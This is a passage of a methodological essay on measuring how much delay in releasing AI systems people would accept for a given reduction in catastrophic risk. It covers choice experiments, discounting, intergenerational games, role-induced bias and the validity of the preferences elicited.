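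Most respondents would therefore accept some downside, but neither poll specified how large it would be. Respondents to the question about China also had to judge for themselves how likely the US was to lose its lead and what would follow. In the Pew survey, over half of American adults thought the US was already behind China or level with it.

The AI Policy Institute asked voters about banning AI systems more powerful than today's until research proves them safe, which is similar to an indefinite delay. Voters preferred the ban to no regulation by 63% to 17%, but preferred mandatory safety standards to the ban by 66% to 21%. They may have thought that standards would remove most of the risk without the wait, but the institute didn't ask how much risk they expected either policy to remove.

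The institute's figures also allow a test of the logit model, which predicts that odds multiply across comparisons. Excluding people who weren't sure, standards beat the ban by about 3.1 to 1, and the ban beat no regulation by 3.7 to 1. Standards should therefore beat no regulation by about 11.6 to 1, which is fairly close to the actual result of 9.8 to 1.

The model does badly on data centres. From the first two comparisons, it predicts that voters would prefer regulated data centres to unregulated ones by about 3.4 to 1, but the observed ratio was 12 to 1. This is probably because voters disagreed about whether to have a data centre nearby, while almost everyone with an opinion wanted rules if one was built. A single set of coefficients can't describe both the disagreement and the agreement. Researchers can let the coefficients differ between people, which also shows whether an average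 rate hides groups with very different rates.

A logit model doesn't always produce a trade-off rate. *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed* (Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle, 2026) used one to analyse whom 2,000 American adults would trust to manage advanced AI. Each extra point of importance that people gave to monitoring AI, on a ten-point scale, was associated with about 23% higher odds of choosing a multinational partnership over "none of the above". This shows which people prefer which manager, but because everyone saw the same list of options, the analysis can't show how much of one feature anyone would exchange for another.

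### Officials, developers and economists

There is much less evidence about the people who make these decisions. Abendroth-Dias's *Who, why, and when to regulate AI?* combined 65 interviews with a survey experiment on 1,310 people. The participants included policymakers, technology regulators, lobbyists and members of the general public in the EU and US. The experiment varied the kind of risk people read about, such as disinformation, job losses or harm to children online, but did not vary a delay or a probability of catastrophe.

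*Elite-Public Perceptual Dynamics on AI Governance*, a paper for an April 2026 conference, uses a conjoint experiment to compare the views of South Korean public servants and citizens. In *Why Do Civil Servants Delegate Empathic Engagement with Clients to Artificial Intelligence*, König and Weißmüller use a choice experiment to study when civil servants would let AI handle conversations that need empathy. Doing so could reduce their workload but make the contact less genuine. No one seems to have published a choice experiment that measures how much delay AI developers would accept for a given reduction in risk.

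Economists have calculated trade-off rates without asking anyone to choose between AI policies. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?* starts from the value US policymakers place on a life, roughly $10 million. At that value, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, which is more than a year's economic output per head. If each year of delay cost each person 5% of that output, the same valuation would justify roughly 20 years of delay for each percentage point of risk avoided, ten times the rate in the logit example.

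*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) instead assumes a planner who acts for everyone. With one set of assumed preferences, the planner would give up at least 70% of yearly consumption to eliminate an immediate 10% risk of extinction. With others, the planner wouldn't build the technology at all, or would give up almost all consumption to avoid the risk. These calculations can help check whether a policy is consistent with the values a government applies elsewhere. They can't show what players, voters or officials would choose, because the preferences are assumed.

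### Choice tasks before, during and after a game

Adding choice tasks to a game would give researchers comparable answers from people who also face a responsive rival. Each player could do a short set of tasks at three points.

Before the game, players work alone through about ten pairs of policies, choosing the one they personally prefer in each. This records their preferences before they have a role or have heard the facilitator talk about AI. In one pair, one policy should have both a longer delay and a higher risk than the other, since anyone who chooses it has probably misread the task.

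**During the game**, the facilitator stops play just before a release decision and gives every player a pair of options based on the current game state. Players choose privately before their team discusses it, first in role and then as themselves. The difference between the two answers shows how much the role affects their choice. The facilitator can also randomise whether to tell players, through an intelligence report, that the rival has stopped. Players have more reason to take the in-role choice seriously if one of their in-role answers determines what happens next, although the consequences remain inside the game.

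After the game, players answer the original pairs again in a different order. They should do this before the debrief, because facilitators often use it to explain the lessons they want players to learn.

Players also need to report each time how much of the stated risk reduction they believe. Suppose the delay coefficient stays at −0.30 and the risk coefficient goes from −0.60 before the game to −0.90 after it. The rate appears to rise from 2 to 3 years of delay per point of risk. But if players believed half of each stated reduction before the game and three-quarters after it, dividing the risk coefficients by those proportions gives −1.20 both times, or 4 years per point they believed in. In that case, the game made the safety work more convincing but didn't change how much players care about the future.

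The tasks may also change what people want. In Lundgren and Tallberg's experiment, the preference for government over company rules was 3 to 4 points stronger in the second and third sets of pairs than in the first, although the order of the subjects was random. That shift is about as large as the overall preference. The preference for safety did not change significantly.

An and Zhu (2026), in *Justifying Privacy Intrusions through AI Policy Trade-offs*, have registered an experiment on this problem. They plan to have 2,000 people rate the importance of efficiency, safety and privacy in AI traffic management. Next, 1,800 of them will choose between traffic systems in two tasks, while the other 200 read a neutral description. Everyone will then rate the three goals again. If ratings change only among the people who chose, it won't be clear whether choosing or reading about the trade-offs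 changed them. A third group could read about the same systems without choosing, to help separate the two effects.

A study of a game could include a similar test. Researchers would randomly assign people to play the game or not, and separately to do or skip the first set of tasks. Everyone would do the final set. Among people who skipped the first set, comparing players with non-players would show the game's effect. Among non-players, comparing those who did the first set with those who skipped it would show the effect of doing those tasks.

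One session is too small to estimate the trade-off rate precisely. Twelve players with ten pairs each make 120 choices. If the delays in each pair differed by two years, the 95% interval around a delay coefficient of −0.30 would run from about −0.50 to −0.10, even if one player's ten answers were as informative as answers from ten different people. With the risk coefficient fixed at −0.60, the rate could be anywhere from 1.2 to 6 years per point. With 119 players, as in RAND's ten Viral Uplift exercises, the range would narrow to about 1.7 to 2.5 years if every session used the same pairs.

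## How the time horizon changes what people choose

The delay people would accept to remove a percentage point of risk depends partly on when they expect the harm. Someone who would accept two years of delay to avoid an accident next year might accept only a few weeks to avoid the same accident in 2080. The time horizon, which is how much of the future a decision-maker considers or a game covers, can therefore change this trade-off rate even when nothing else changes.

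### Discounting a delay

A discount rate is the yearly rate at which a future benefit or harm loses weight in a present decision. Under exponential discounting the rate is the same every year, so at a rate *r*, a benefit of *X* that arrives in *t* years is worth

*X* ÷ (1 + *r*)^*t*

today. Suppose that delaying the release of an AI system costs society 10 units of benefit now and avoids an expected loss of 30 units in 15 years. (An expected loss is the size of a loss times its probability, so this could be a 3% chance of losing 1,000.) At 3% a year, the avoided loss is worth 30 ÷ 1.03^15 = 19.3 today, so delay wins. At 8% it is worth 9.5, so deployment wins. The two options are equally good at about 7.6%.

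The date of the loss matters as much as the discount rate. At a 3% rate, the delay is worthwhile only if the loss would occur within about 37 years. Avoiding the same loss 100 years from now is worth 1.6 units today.

Present bias is extra weight on the immediate present. The usual way to model it is to give anything that happens now its full weight and to multiply everything later by a further factor β, so that a later benefit is worth

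β × *X* ÷ (1 + *r*)^*t*.

With a rate of 3% and a β of 0.5, the avoided loss is worth 9.6, so the person prefers to deploy. But suppose someone asks the same person today about a release due in ten years. The delay would cost 10 units in year 10 and avoid the loss in year 25, so β applies to both. Today the cost is worth 3.7 and the avoided loss 7.2, so the person prefers delay. In year 10, however, the person will prefer to deploy.

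The same person can seem patient to a researcher who asks only about a distant AI release, and impatient to one who asks only about a release today. A country full of such people might sign a treaty to pause starting in ten years, then want to leave it once it took effect.

### Four reasons to choose the present

Impatience is only one reason someone might refuse to give something up now for a benefit later. Each person in this table could turn down the same delay.

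| Reason | Example | What would change the choice |
|---|---|---|
| Impatience | A voter cares less about harm in 15 years than about harm now | An earlier date for a benefit that is already certain |
| Doubt that the benefit will arrive | An engineer thinks the safety work may fail | Better evidence that the work succeeds |
| Distrust of the institution | A citizen expects the government to abandon the safety programme | A binding commitment, or a different institution in charge |
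| A short term of office | A minister leaves in four years and cares mainly about her record | A longer term, or credit for results after she leaves |

A patient person who doubts that the programme will last can make choices that look the same as those of a less patient person who is certain it will. For example, a person with a discount rate of 3% might think there is a 5% chance each year that politicians will abandon the programme. The chance that it lasts 15 years is then 0.95^15, or 46%, so the avoided loss is worth 8.9 units to him and he deploys. His choices look like those of someone who is certain the programme will last but has a discount rate of 8.4%.

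Someone who has no present bias but thinks the safety work has an even chance of failing also values the avoided loss at 9.6. Asking both people about a release ten years away shows the difference between them. The doubter then values the loss from delaying at 7.4 in today's terms and the loss it avoids at 7.2, so he still chooses deployment, while the person with present bias switches to delay.

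If the minister counts only what happens while she is in office, the delay loses 10 units and gains nothing, even if she doesn't discount the future. Real politicians have timed unpopular policies with this in mind. According to the political scientist Paul Pierson, Margaret Thatcher and Ronald Reagan scheduled the deepest cuts to public pensions to begin more than a decade after the reforms passed. But elections can't explain everything, because democracies differ substantially in how willing they are to invest in the long term, as Jacobs (2016) points out in *Policy making for the long term in advanced democracies*.

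### What surveys have found about impatience and doubt

The best-known attempt to separate these reasons is *Why Do Citizens Discount the Future?* (Jacobs and Matthews, 2012), which found that Americans supported a policy less when its benefits were further away. Jacobs and Matthews attributed this largely to uncertainty about whether the policy would work and whether politicians would stick to it, and found little evidence of impatience.

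*Does Timing Matter?* (Jacobs and Matthews, 2008), an earlier paper on the first wave of the survey, describes the experiment. In February 2008, 1,067 American adults read a short briefing about Social Security, the public pension programme. It said the programme would run into financial trouble, and that a small tax rise and benefit cut now would avoid much larger ones later. Some participants read that the trouble would come in 5 years, others in 10 or 40.

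Support for the reform, on a scale from 0 to 1, was about 0.10 higher when the trouble was 5 years away than when it was 40 years away, a moderate effect given average support of 0.40. Increasing the later benefits to compensate for the wait made no detectable difference, so participants seem to have responded to the date without calculating a return. Half of those who had read "40 years" didn't fully believe it, and said afterwards that they expected trouble within 20.

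The effect of the time horizon seemed to depend heavily on trust. Among participants who thought the government wasted a lot of tax money and had received no reassurance about the plan, willingness to pay was about 18 points lower (out of 100) for the 40-year benefit than for the 5-year one. Among more trusting participants, there was no detectable difference.

This result needs some caution because it appeared with only one of the three questions about trust, and only when the survey asked whether people would be willing to pay for the reform. The researchers also couldn't assign trust at random, so the people who distrusted the government may have differed in other ways. They did tell some participants, chosen at random, that experts expected the plan to work, but this hardly changed anyone's expectations and did not reduce the effect of the date. In a later summary, *Far-sighted policymaking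 is hard. Here's how to make it easier* (2013), Jacobs and Matthews say that such reassurance did shrink the effect significantly. The published study included a second wave from the summer of 2008, which may explain the difference.

Their follow-up studies varied the institution instead. Americans were more willing to pay higher taxes when a trust fund would hold the money for a specific purpose. They were also more willing to pay higher fuel taxes for infrastructure if their local government, rather than Congress, would oversee the project. This is useful evidence that people care who keeps the promise, although they might also prefer local control of short projects.

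Results from other countries are less clear about trust. In February 2019, 830 Finns chose between policies that varied in seven ways, including when the benefits would arrive. Policies with benefits in 5 to 10 years were as popular as those with benefits within 2 years. A wait of 20 to 30 years made people about 4 percentage points less likely to choose a policy, compared with 19 points for a large tax rise. Political trust made no detectable difference to the effect of waiting, but only 87 participants counted as highly trusting, which could easily be too few to show a difference.

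People might also prefer early benefits because they expect to be dead before the later ones arrive. Barnfield (2024), in *Policy discounting across and beyond the lifespan*, tested this with 2,405 people in the UK, who chose between policies that would save different numbers of lives after different delays. Support did not drop sharply around the end of life, as it should if people cared mainly about their own lifetimes. Among people aged 55 and over, moving the benefit from 10 years away to 30 made them 10 percentage points less likely to choose a policy, and moving it from 30 to 50 lowered the likelihood by another 9 points. The two drops were almost the same, even though many of these people would die within 30 years or between 30 and 50 years from now.

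Barnfield also found that people much preferred saving 100,000 lives in the distant future to saving 500 within their own lifetimes. This choice doesn't require much patience, because the distant option saves 200 times as many lives. If the two dates were 50 years apart, anyone with a discount rate below about 11% would make the same choice, including the person who deployed at 8% in the example above. To find out whether people would delay AI for a distant benefit, researchers would need to offer choices in which the two benefits are much closer in size.

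Standard survey questions about money have a similar problem. In *Measuring time preferences in large surveys*, Bechtel, Jensen and colleagues (2023) warn that these questions mix up people's attitudes to time with their attitudes to risk, since a later payment is also less certain. They tested an affordable version of a laboratory method called convex time budgets, in which people divide a sum between an earlier and a later payment at different rates of return. A study of AI delays could use this task to measure each player's patience, and then vary how certain the safety benefit is and who would enforce the wait.

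### How a game sets the horizon

A game's rules can make even very patient players look short-sighted. Intelligence Rising covers 10 to 14 years, so it would end before the loss in the worked example occurred. Its facilitators described government policies as short-sighted, but a player who wanted to avoid harm in year 15 could not see the result.

Designers affect the horizon through the number of years in each turn, the ending, the length of time each player stays and the scoring. A random ending has the most precise effect. If a game has a 0.2 chance of ending after each round, a player has a 0.8 chance of reaching the next round, a 0.64 chance of reaching the one after, and so on. A payoff of *X* that arrives *k* rounds later is therefore worth

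0.8^*k* × *X*

on average. This is the same as exponential discounting with a discount factor of 0.8, where the discount factor is the weight on the next round relative to this one. The paid race experiment used this chance of ending from its fifth round onwards.

What this means in years depends on the length of a round. If a round represents two years, a loss in 15 years is 7.5 rounds away, and avoiding it is worth only 30 × 0.8^7.5 = 5.6 units, so even a player with no impatience should deploy. If a round represents ten years, the same loss is 1.5 rounds away, and avoiding it is worth 21.5 units, so the player should delay. Changing the label on each round from "two years" to "ten years" could therefore lead a group of apparently reckless players to choose cautiously.

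A random ending matches discounting only for players who care about their average payoff and understand the odds. It also makes players doubt whether the future will happen, which is different from being impatient for it, so the 0.8 describes the game and shouldn't be treated as a measurement of the players' patience.

A known last round has a different effect. Suppose two developers each earn 3 per round if both hold back and 1 if both rush. If only one rushes, it earns 5. In the last round, each does better by rushing, because the other can no longer retaliate. Both can foresee this, so neither gains by holding back in the second-to-last round, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. If the ending is unknown and each round has a 0.8 chance of being followed by another, holding back can make sense. If rushing once would make the other developer rush in every later round, holding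 back earns an average total of 3 ÷ 0.2 = 15. Rushing earns 5 immediately and an average of 4 in later rounds, for a total of 9. A sudden burst of unsafe development at the end of a game may therefore show only that players knew it was the last turn.

Players who leave before the consequences arrive have no selfish reason to prevent them. In *Having a stake in the future and perceived population density* (2021), Chang, Kristensen and colleagues gave some participants a 50% chance of inheriting the shared resource themselves in the next generation. This increased cooperation, except when participants also heard the sound of people chatting. A policy game could similarly tell each minister that she might return to office in the final turn. If she then became much more cautious, her earlier haste probably came more from expecting to leave than from how she weighed the future.

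If the game counts only the money and power that each team has on the last turn, harm after the game doesn't affect the score. A designer could subtract the expected later harm from each team's score, but would have to decide how heavily to discount it. In the worked example, players who wanted a high score would delay at a discount rate of 3% and deploy at 8%, so the result would reflect the designer's rate. To learn about the players' own rate, it is better to have the later harm fall on real people whom the players can choose to protect.

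### Passing a resource to the next group

In *Cooperating with the future*, Hauser, Rand and colleagues (2014) built a game in which the next generation is another group of participants. Five players share a pool of 100 units, and each can take up to 20. If they take 50 or fewer in total, the pool refills for the next group; otherwise, every later group gets nothing. Each group has an 80% chance of being followed by another.

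The players can't gain from later groups, so a purely selfish player takes 20 however likely it is that another group will follow. Taking 10 or less means giving up money for strangers.

When players decided individually, 68% took 10 or less, but only 4 of the 18 pools that went on to a second group had refilled, and none survived to a fourth group. Hauser and colleagues then had each group vote and gave every player the median of the five proposals. All 20 pools survived until the game ended.

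Most of the improvement could come from the voting rule alone. Suppose each player has a 68% chance of wanting 10 units and otherwise wants 20. Without a vote, the pool refills only if all five want 10, because one person who takes 20 brings the total to 60. The chance of that is about 15%. With a vote, only three of the five need to want 10, so the chance rises to 81% with the same preferences. In the experiment, the share of cooperative players also rose to 88%, probably because people no longer worried that someone else would ruin their effort, and that share would raise the chance to 99%.

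A clear majority in both versions were willing to give something up for the future, but anyone who looked only at the pools would have concluded that the voters cared far more about it than the other players did. People could easily make the same mistake about AI companies, because a single fast release can hide that most people in the industry would have preferred to wait.

Voting rarely preserved the pool unless it bound everyone. In another version, three players were bound by a vote among themselves while the other two took what they liked. When Hauser and colleagues used the participants' decisions to simulate 15 generations of play, 84% of pools survived if the vote bound all five players and 1.5% if it bound only three. An agreement between three of five AI developers might fail in the same way if either of the other two could cause the harm alone.

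The researchers also varied the chance that another group would follow. Lowering it from 80% to 60% cuts the average number of later groups from 4 to 1.5. Under voting, each ten-point drop in that chance made a pool only about 5 percentage points less likely to survive, while an equal reduction in the amount players could safely take made it about 15 points less likely. The players apparently cared more about their own sacrifice than about how many people would benefit from it.

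The game is much simpler than a decision about AI, since players know exactly how much they can take and what happens if they take more. The people who benefit also play soon afterwards. In *Neural mechanisms underlying interindividual differences in intergenerational sustainable behavior*, the next group played about seven days later, which made the delay more realistic. A week is still short, but players have real people to protect, and those people have to wait to see the results.

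### Speaking for people not yet born

Voting helps only if enough of the present generation care about later ones. The economist Tatsuyoshi Saijo and his colleagues in Japan have tried adding an "imaginary future generation", whose members join a present-day discussion on behalf of people who will live later. *Future Design* (Saijo, 2018) describes the programme, which includes laboratory experiments, field experiments and work with local governments.

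The main laboratory test is in *Negotiating with the future* (Kamijo, Komiya and colleagues, 2016). In each chain, five groups of three Japanese students decided in turn, without knowing how many groups would follow. Each group had up to ten minutes to choose between two options and divide the money. The first group could take 3,600 yen, which reduced the amounts on offer to every later group by 900 yen, or take 2,700 yen and leave those amounts unchanged.

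In some chains, one of the three students had instructions to negotiate on behalf of the later groups. That student's pay still depended on the current group's decision.

| | No spokesperson | With a spokesperson |
|---|---|---|
| Groups choosing the sustainable option | 7 of 25 (28%) | 21 of 35 (60%) |
| Students favouring it by the end, excluding spokespeople | 28% | 54% |
| Spokespeople favouring it by the end | – | 70% |

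The middle row matters most, because the spokespeople were following instructions and the others were not. It suggests that hearing the case for later groups persuaded some students to give up money. Of the spokespeople, 30% favoured the option that hurt the people they represented.

The 60 decisions are weaker evidence than 60 independent decisions would be, because they came from only 12 chains and each group could see what earlier groups in its chain had chosen. A selfish first choice may have encouraged the next group to be selfish too. One way to allow for this is to treat each chain's total number of sustainable choices as a single observation. Randomly reshuffling the 12 totals between the two conditions produces a gap at least as large as the observed one about 5% of the time, compared with the 2% that Kamijo and colleagues report for the separate decisions. The effect is probably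 real, but its size is very uncertain.

The students may also have tried to please the experimenters. Kamijo and colleagues acknowledge that professors gave the instructions and that social norms may put more pressure on students in Japan than elsewhere. Participants could also see members of later groups in the waiting room, whereas people making decisions today can't see those who will be born in 2100.

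The spokesperson seemed to help most in groups where at least one member was not "prosocial", meaning that their questionnaire answers didn't show a general concern for other people's outcomes. Among these groups, 13 of the 21 with a spokesperson chose the sustainable option, compared with none of the 9 without one. When all three members were prosocial, 8 of the 14 groups with a spokesperson chose it, compared with 7 of the 16 without one. But participants filled in the questionnaire after deciding, so the discussion could have influenced their answers.

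In a game about AI, one player could represent people living in 2075, and researchers could compare how long a delay the other players accept with and without that player. The representative wouldn't necessarily argue for delay, because people in 2075 would want to avoid a catastrophe but might also want the medicines and wealth that earlier AI could have produced. In the Japanese experiment, by contrast, one option was clearly better for later groups.

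### Concern about near and distant AI harms

Some critics of AI safety worry that talk of human extinction distracts people from harms that AI already causes, such as bias and misinformation. Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested this in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, using three online experiments with 10,800 people in the US and UK during 2024. Participants read either no headlines or five headlines about existential risk, immediate harms or the benefits of AI. They then rated how capable AI was of causing different outcomes and, in the later experiments, how likely the outcomes were and how much they would matter.

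The existential headlines made people think AI was more capable of causing a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They didn't consistently reduce concern about immediate harms. In the second experiment, people who had read them rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, but the difference narrowly missed significance after correction for multiple tests. In the third and largest experiment, the difference was small and in the other direction.

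This is good evidence that people can worry about both kinds of harm at once. It is weaker evidence about how they would spend a limited budget, because a participant could give every harm a ten. If a government could fund only better checks on today's hiring software or research on controlling future systems, headlines about existential risk might still change which one people chose.

Participants also rated existential risks as less likely than immediate ones. The question covered only the next ten years, so someone who expected a catastrophe in 2045 could sensibly give it a low rating. Repeating the question for the next 10, 30 and 100 years would show how much of the difference was due to the ten-year limit.

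Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, argue that campaigns about extinction have failed to mobilise the public and that people become more concerned when they hear about nearer harms, such as job loss or damage to mental health. They tested messages on 1,063 people. Two of the four authors work for the Seismic Foundation, which campaigns on AI, so they had a practical interest in finding messages that mobilise people. Their argument is compatible with Hoes and Gilardi's experiments, since a message can fail to mobilise people without distracting them from anything else.

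Neither result shows that people put a low value on the distant future. A lost job would come sooner than extinction, but it is also easier to imagine, more personal and, in most people's eyes, more likely. A campaigner may not need to know which of these differences matters most, but a researcher calculating a discount rate would have to isolate the effect of timing by comparing the same harm at different dates.

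### A benchmark for growth against extinction

In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024), the economist Charles Jones calculates how much extinction risk a society should accept in return for faster growth. In a simple version of his model, society chooses how long to run a powerful AI system. Each year of use raises everyone's consumption by about 10% and carries a 1% chance of human extinction. When society switches the system off, it keeps the higher income, but the growth and the risk stop.

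Another year is worthwhile as long as the extra income is worth more than the risk to life:

10% > 1% × (value of a year of life ÷ a year's consumption).

Society should therefore stop when a year of life is worth ten times a year's consumption. Jones starts from a ratio of about 6, based on American estimates. The ratio rises as people become richer, because they have more to lose by dying and less need for extra money. How fast it rises depends on how quickly extra income stops making people better off.

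| Value of each doubling of income | Years of use | Final consumption | Total extinction risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same as the doubling before | 40 | 55 times the original | 33% |
| Half as much as the doubling before | 4.5 | 1.6 times the original | 4% |

Both assumptions are common in economics, but under one, society would be justified in accepting a one-in-three chance of extinction, while under the other, it would stop using AI within five years. Jones also finds that society should accept more risk if AI would reduce ordinary deaths, because it would then be weighing lives against lives instead of lives against income.

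The discount rate makes no difference to this simple calculation. Discounting shrinks the gain and the loss by the same proportion, because higher income would benefit people in every later year and extinction would take away all of those years. In the worked example at the start of this section, the rate mattered because the loss came immediately and the gain came 15 years later. Whether patience affects someone's choice about AI therefore depends on when they expect the gains and harms to arrive, so a game has to specify the timing.

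Researchers could give players Jones's figures and ask when they would switch the system off. If one player stopped after four years and another after forty, they might be equally patient but disagree about the value of a much larger income.

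## Whether the elicited preferences can be trusted

A player who says she would switch off the AI system in Jones's model after four years has given a precise answer, but before a government relies on it, researchers should check that it is her own view, that she would act on it if something were at stake, and that she would give much the same answer next month. These are questions about validity, which is how well a method measures what it is meant to measure. Researchers can test all three, provided they decide beforehand which results would make them reject the answers.

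### The player's view or the role's

The slides for *A Strategic Exploration of AI Futures* tell players to "try to embody the character and act as they may act", but Gruetzemacher and colleagues noticed that even American players struggled to switch quickly from playing a president of one party to playing a president of the other. A move may therefore reflect a mix of what the player wants, what she thinks the character wants, and what she was doing last turn.

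A role can also change what a player believes. In an experiment reported in *Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining* (Babcock, Loewenstein and colleagues, 1995), pairs of participants tried to settle a lawsuit in which a motorcyclist claimed $100,000 after a collision with a car. Both participants read the same 27 pages of testimony and predicted what a judge had awarded. Some learned which side they were on before reading the testimony, and others only afterwards, just before negotiating (Autor, 2006, *Bargaining, Perception, Advocacy and Bias*). Pairs who knew their roles while reading settled less often. The researchers thought people find it easier to read evidence in a biased way than to revise an unbiased estimate they have already made.

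The size of that effect is uncertain. Hippel and Hoeppner (2019), in *Biased judgements of fairness in bargaining*, repeated the experiment in a computer laboratory and found a much smaller difference in the same direction. They call the replication a success, although their statistical analysis mostly favored there being no effect.

*Lawyers' Role-Induced Bias Arises Fast and Persists Despite Intervention* (Spamann, 2020) provides stronger evidence. Over six semesters, 391 law students took randomly assigned roles in a mock Supreme Court case about insider trading and then predicted the real outcome. Half of those who had argued for the government predicted that it would win, compared with 40% of those who had played judges and 20% of those who had argued against it. In most of the classes, students had learned their roles less than an hour earlier, whereas a session of Intelligence Rising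 lasts about four hours.

Spamann also reminded some students, before they predicted, that he now wanted their opinion as neutral observers. The gap between the two sides was 26 percentage points with the reminder and 31 without it. Only 51 of the students who had argued a side in class saw the reminder, too few to rule out that it removed most of the bias or made it worse. Still, there is no sign that people can set aside a role just because someone asks them to.

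It is worth stopping a game to ask players for two answers, one in role and one as themselves, because a large difference between the answers shows that the role matters. But a small difference could mean either that the role had little effect or that it changed both answers. Only the choices players made before they learned their roles can show which.

Asking people to list the weaknesses in their own case seems to reduce the bias more than telling them about it. Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff (1997), in *Creating Convergence*, used the same lawsuit with 49 pairs of business students and asked some of them to make such lists before negotiating. Nine of the 26 pairs without lists failed to settle, compared with one of the 23 pairs with them. The average gap between the two sides' predictions of the award was about $21,800 without the lists and $4,700 with them. In earlier work, the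 researchers had found that telling people about the bias had no effect, apparently because people expected it only in their opponents.

A facilitator could use the same exercise before asking players for their own views. Players who had been developers would write down the best reasons against releasing early, and those who had been regulators the best reasons against waiting. The exercise could itself push people towards the other side's view, so researchers would need to check its effect in both roles.

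Random assignment lets researchers test whether the roles have biased the elicited preferences. If chance decides who plays a developer and who plays a regulator, the two groups should have about the same personal preferences. If their private trade-off rates differ substantially after the game, the roles are still affecting those rates. Researchers should also ask both groups how much risk they think a delay removes. These legal experiments measured biased predictions, and the bias in an AI game might likewise be in the players' beliefs.

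### Choices with something at stake

People can say they would accept a two-year delay without having to live through it. Hypothetical bias is the difference between what people choose when the question is hypothetical and what they choose when they have to live with the result. This bias makes a method untrustworthy if real consequences would change the rate at which people trade delay against risk enough to change which policy they prefer.

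Most research comparing hypothetical choices with real ones is about money. In a meta-analysis of 28 studies, James Murphy and colleagues (2005) found that the typical hypothetical valuation was about 1.35 times the real one, although some studies found far larger gaps. There is no good reason to apply this ratio to AI, because a buyer pays only for their own purchase, whereas a delayed release affects everyone who would have used the system. If people did overstate their patience by the same factor, a stated rate of 2 years per percentage point would really be about 1.5.

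Voting is a closer comparison, and the evidence is more encouraging. Some Swiss municipalities used to decide by referendum whether to grant citizenship to individual foreign residents, and voters received a short description of each applicant. Jens Hainmueller, Dominik Hangartner and Teppei Yamamoto (2015) later showed similar descriptions to survey respondents. When respondents compared two applicants side by side, the estimated effects of features such as country of origin were within about two percentage points, on average, of their effects in the real votes. This suggests that choice experiments can capture how people vote on familiar matters. But nobody has yet voted on whether to delay an AI system by a year to reduce the risk of catastrophe by two percentage points, so survey answers to that question can't be checked in the same way.

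The gap between 15% and 91% extra cost in Longyearbyen doesn't help here, because residents had nothing to pay in either case.

Researchers can't make a catastrophe real, but they could give people a small version of the choice with real consequences. Suppose each participant gets three months' free use of an AI tool and can start today or wait up to four weeks. The researchers also plan to give £50 to a charity, but there is a 40% chance that they will cancel the donation. Each week the participant waits lowers that chance by ten percentage points. One group knows that the researchers will carry out its choices, while another answers the same questions as if the choices were real.

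If the second group says it would wait three weeks on average and the first waits only one, people have overstated their patience threefold in this task. I would then be very cautious about using hypothetical questions to estimate how long people would accept delaying AI. A close match between the groups would be only mildly reassuring, since a few weeks without a chatbot is a small loss compared with a year without a medical treatment.

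### Asking the same person again

A natural way to test stability is to repeat the questions a month later and count how many answers have changed. This can make stable preferences look unstable. In the logit example, people choose the one-year delay about 71% of the time. If the random part of their choice is independent on the two occasions, the chance that someone gives the same answer twice is

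0.71² + 0.29² ≈ 59%.

So 41% of people could change their answer even if nobody's preferences had changed. This kind of noise is common. Katherine Clayton and colleagues reran eight prominent conjoint studies and concluded that much of the variation in people's answers was effectively random.

Comparing people's trade-off rates across two sessions is better than comparing their individual answers, because choices can become noisier without the rates changing. The preferences look unstable if the group's average rate moves, or if the people who seemed most patient in the first session are no more patient than anyone else in the second. But stability alone is weak evidence that the preferences can be trusted, since someone who misreads a ten-year risk as a yearly one may do so both times.

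The wording of a scenario can affect people's choices more than the deployment date does. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman (1981) asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease expected to kill 600 people. When told that one programme would save 200 people for certain, 72% chose it over a gamble with the same average number of survivors. When told instead that 400 people would die under that programme, which is the same outcome, only 22% chose it.

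The answers people give in AI choice tasks may also depend on how the risk is described. Safety work that cuts the risk of catastrophe from 6% to 4% also raises the chance of avoiding one from 94% to 96%. The improvement sounds larger in the first description because a third of the risk is removed. Researchers should give each version to half the participants.

Whether a difference between wordings matters depends on the decision. In the licensing example, anyone with a rate between 0.25 and 1 year per percentage point prefers the six-month review. If one wording gives a rate of 0.4 and the other 0.8, the estimate is imprecise, but both rates favour that review. If the rates are 0.2 and 0.8, the group given the first wording prefers no licence at all, so the policy depends on which wording the researcher chose.

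### Whether there is a preference to find

Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic found that people would choose a fairly safe bet over a riskier one with a larger prize, and then put a higher price on the riskier bet. Some psychologists, including Lichtenstein and Slovic, think results like this show that people often construct a preference when asked rather than report one they already have, and that different questions lead them to construct different preferences.

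Dan Ariely, George Loewenstein and Drazen Prelec (2003) described a related problem called coherent arbitrariness. They asked students whether they would buy various products for a dollar price equal to the last two digits of their social security number, then asked the most they would pay. Students with higher numbers generally offered more. But students still offered more for the better of two similar products, so their relative valuations made sense even though an irrelevant number had influenced how much they offered overall.

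The same could happen with delays. If the first pair of policies includes a ten-year wait, a two-year wait may seem short later. A player could then answer every later question consistently and still have a much higher rate than if the first pair had included a six-month wait. Consistency checks such as the one in pairwise comparison wouldn't detect this, but randomly varying the first pair would.

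The economist Charles Plott took a different view, known as the discovered preference hypothesis. He thought people do have consistent preferences but need practice, feedback and incentives to find them, so their first answers to an unfamiliar question are a poor guide. This is a good argument for games, because a player can release advanced AI several times in an afternoon and learn from the results, which nobody can do in real life.

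The feedback players get in a simulation comes from the designer's model. A player who becomes cautious after several simulated disasters has learned how often the game produces disasters, which may be quite different from how often AI will. She needs to know the assumptions behind the odds, and the researcher needs to record whether she accepts them.

Researchers could test whether players are discovering a preference by starting half of them with six-month delays and half with ten-year delays, then letting everyone play four times. If players are discovering a preference, the two groups' rates should move towards each other. If the starting point still separates the groups after the fourth game, a single average rate would be misleading, and the researchers should report the range instead.

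### When playing changes the answer

There is little evidence about how AI games change players' views. In 2024, Gruetzemacher and colleagues cited a forthcoming evaluation of Intelligence Rising's participants by Mani and colleagues, but there is little sign that it has been published. HvA, a Dutch university of applied sciences, collected 28 questionnaires about a large multi-team game called Age of Intelligence, covering what players had experienced and learned and which parts of the game had contributed. The answers could help teachers improve the game, but they don't show whether anyone became more willing to wait for AI.

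Organisers of public deliberations more often ask participants the same questions before and after the discussion. In 2023, Meta and Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab did this with members of the public in four countries who met online. The participants mainly discussed how AI chatbots should behave, not how long people would wait for them.

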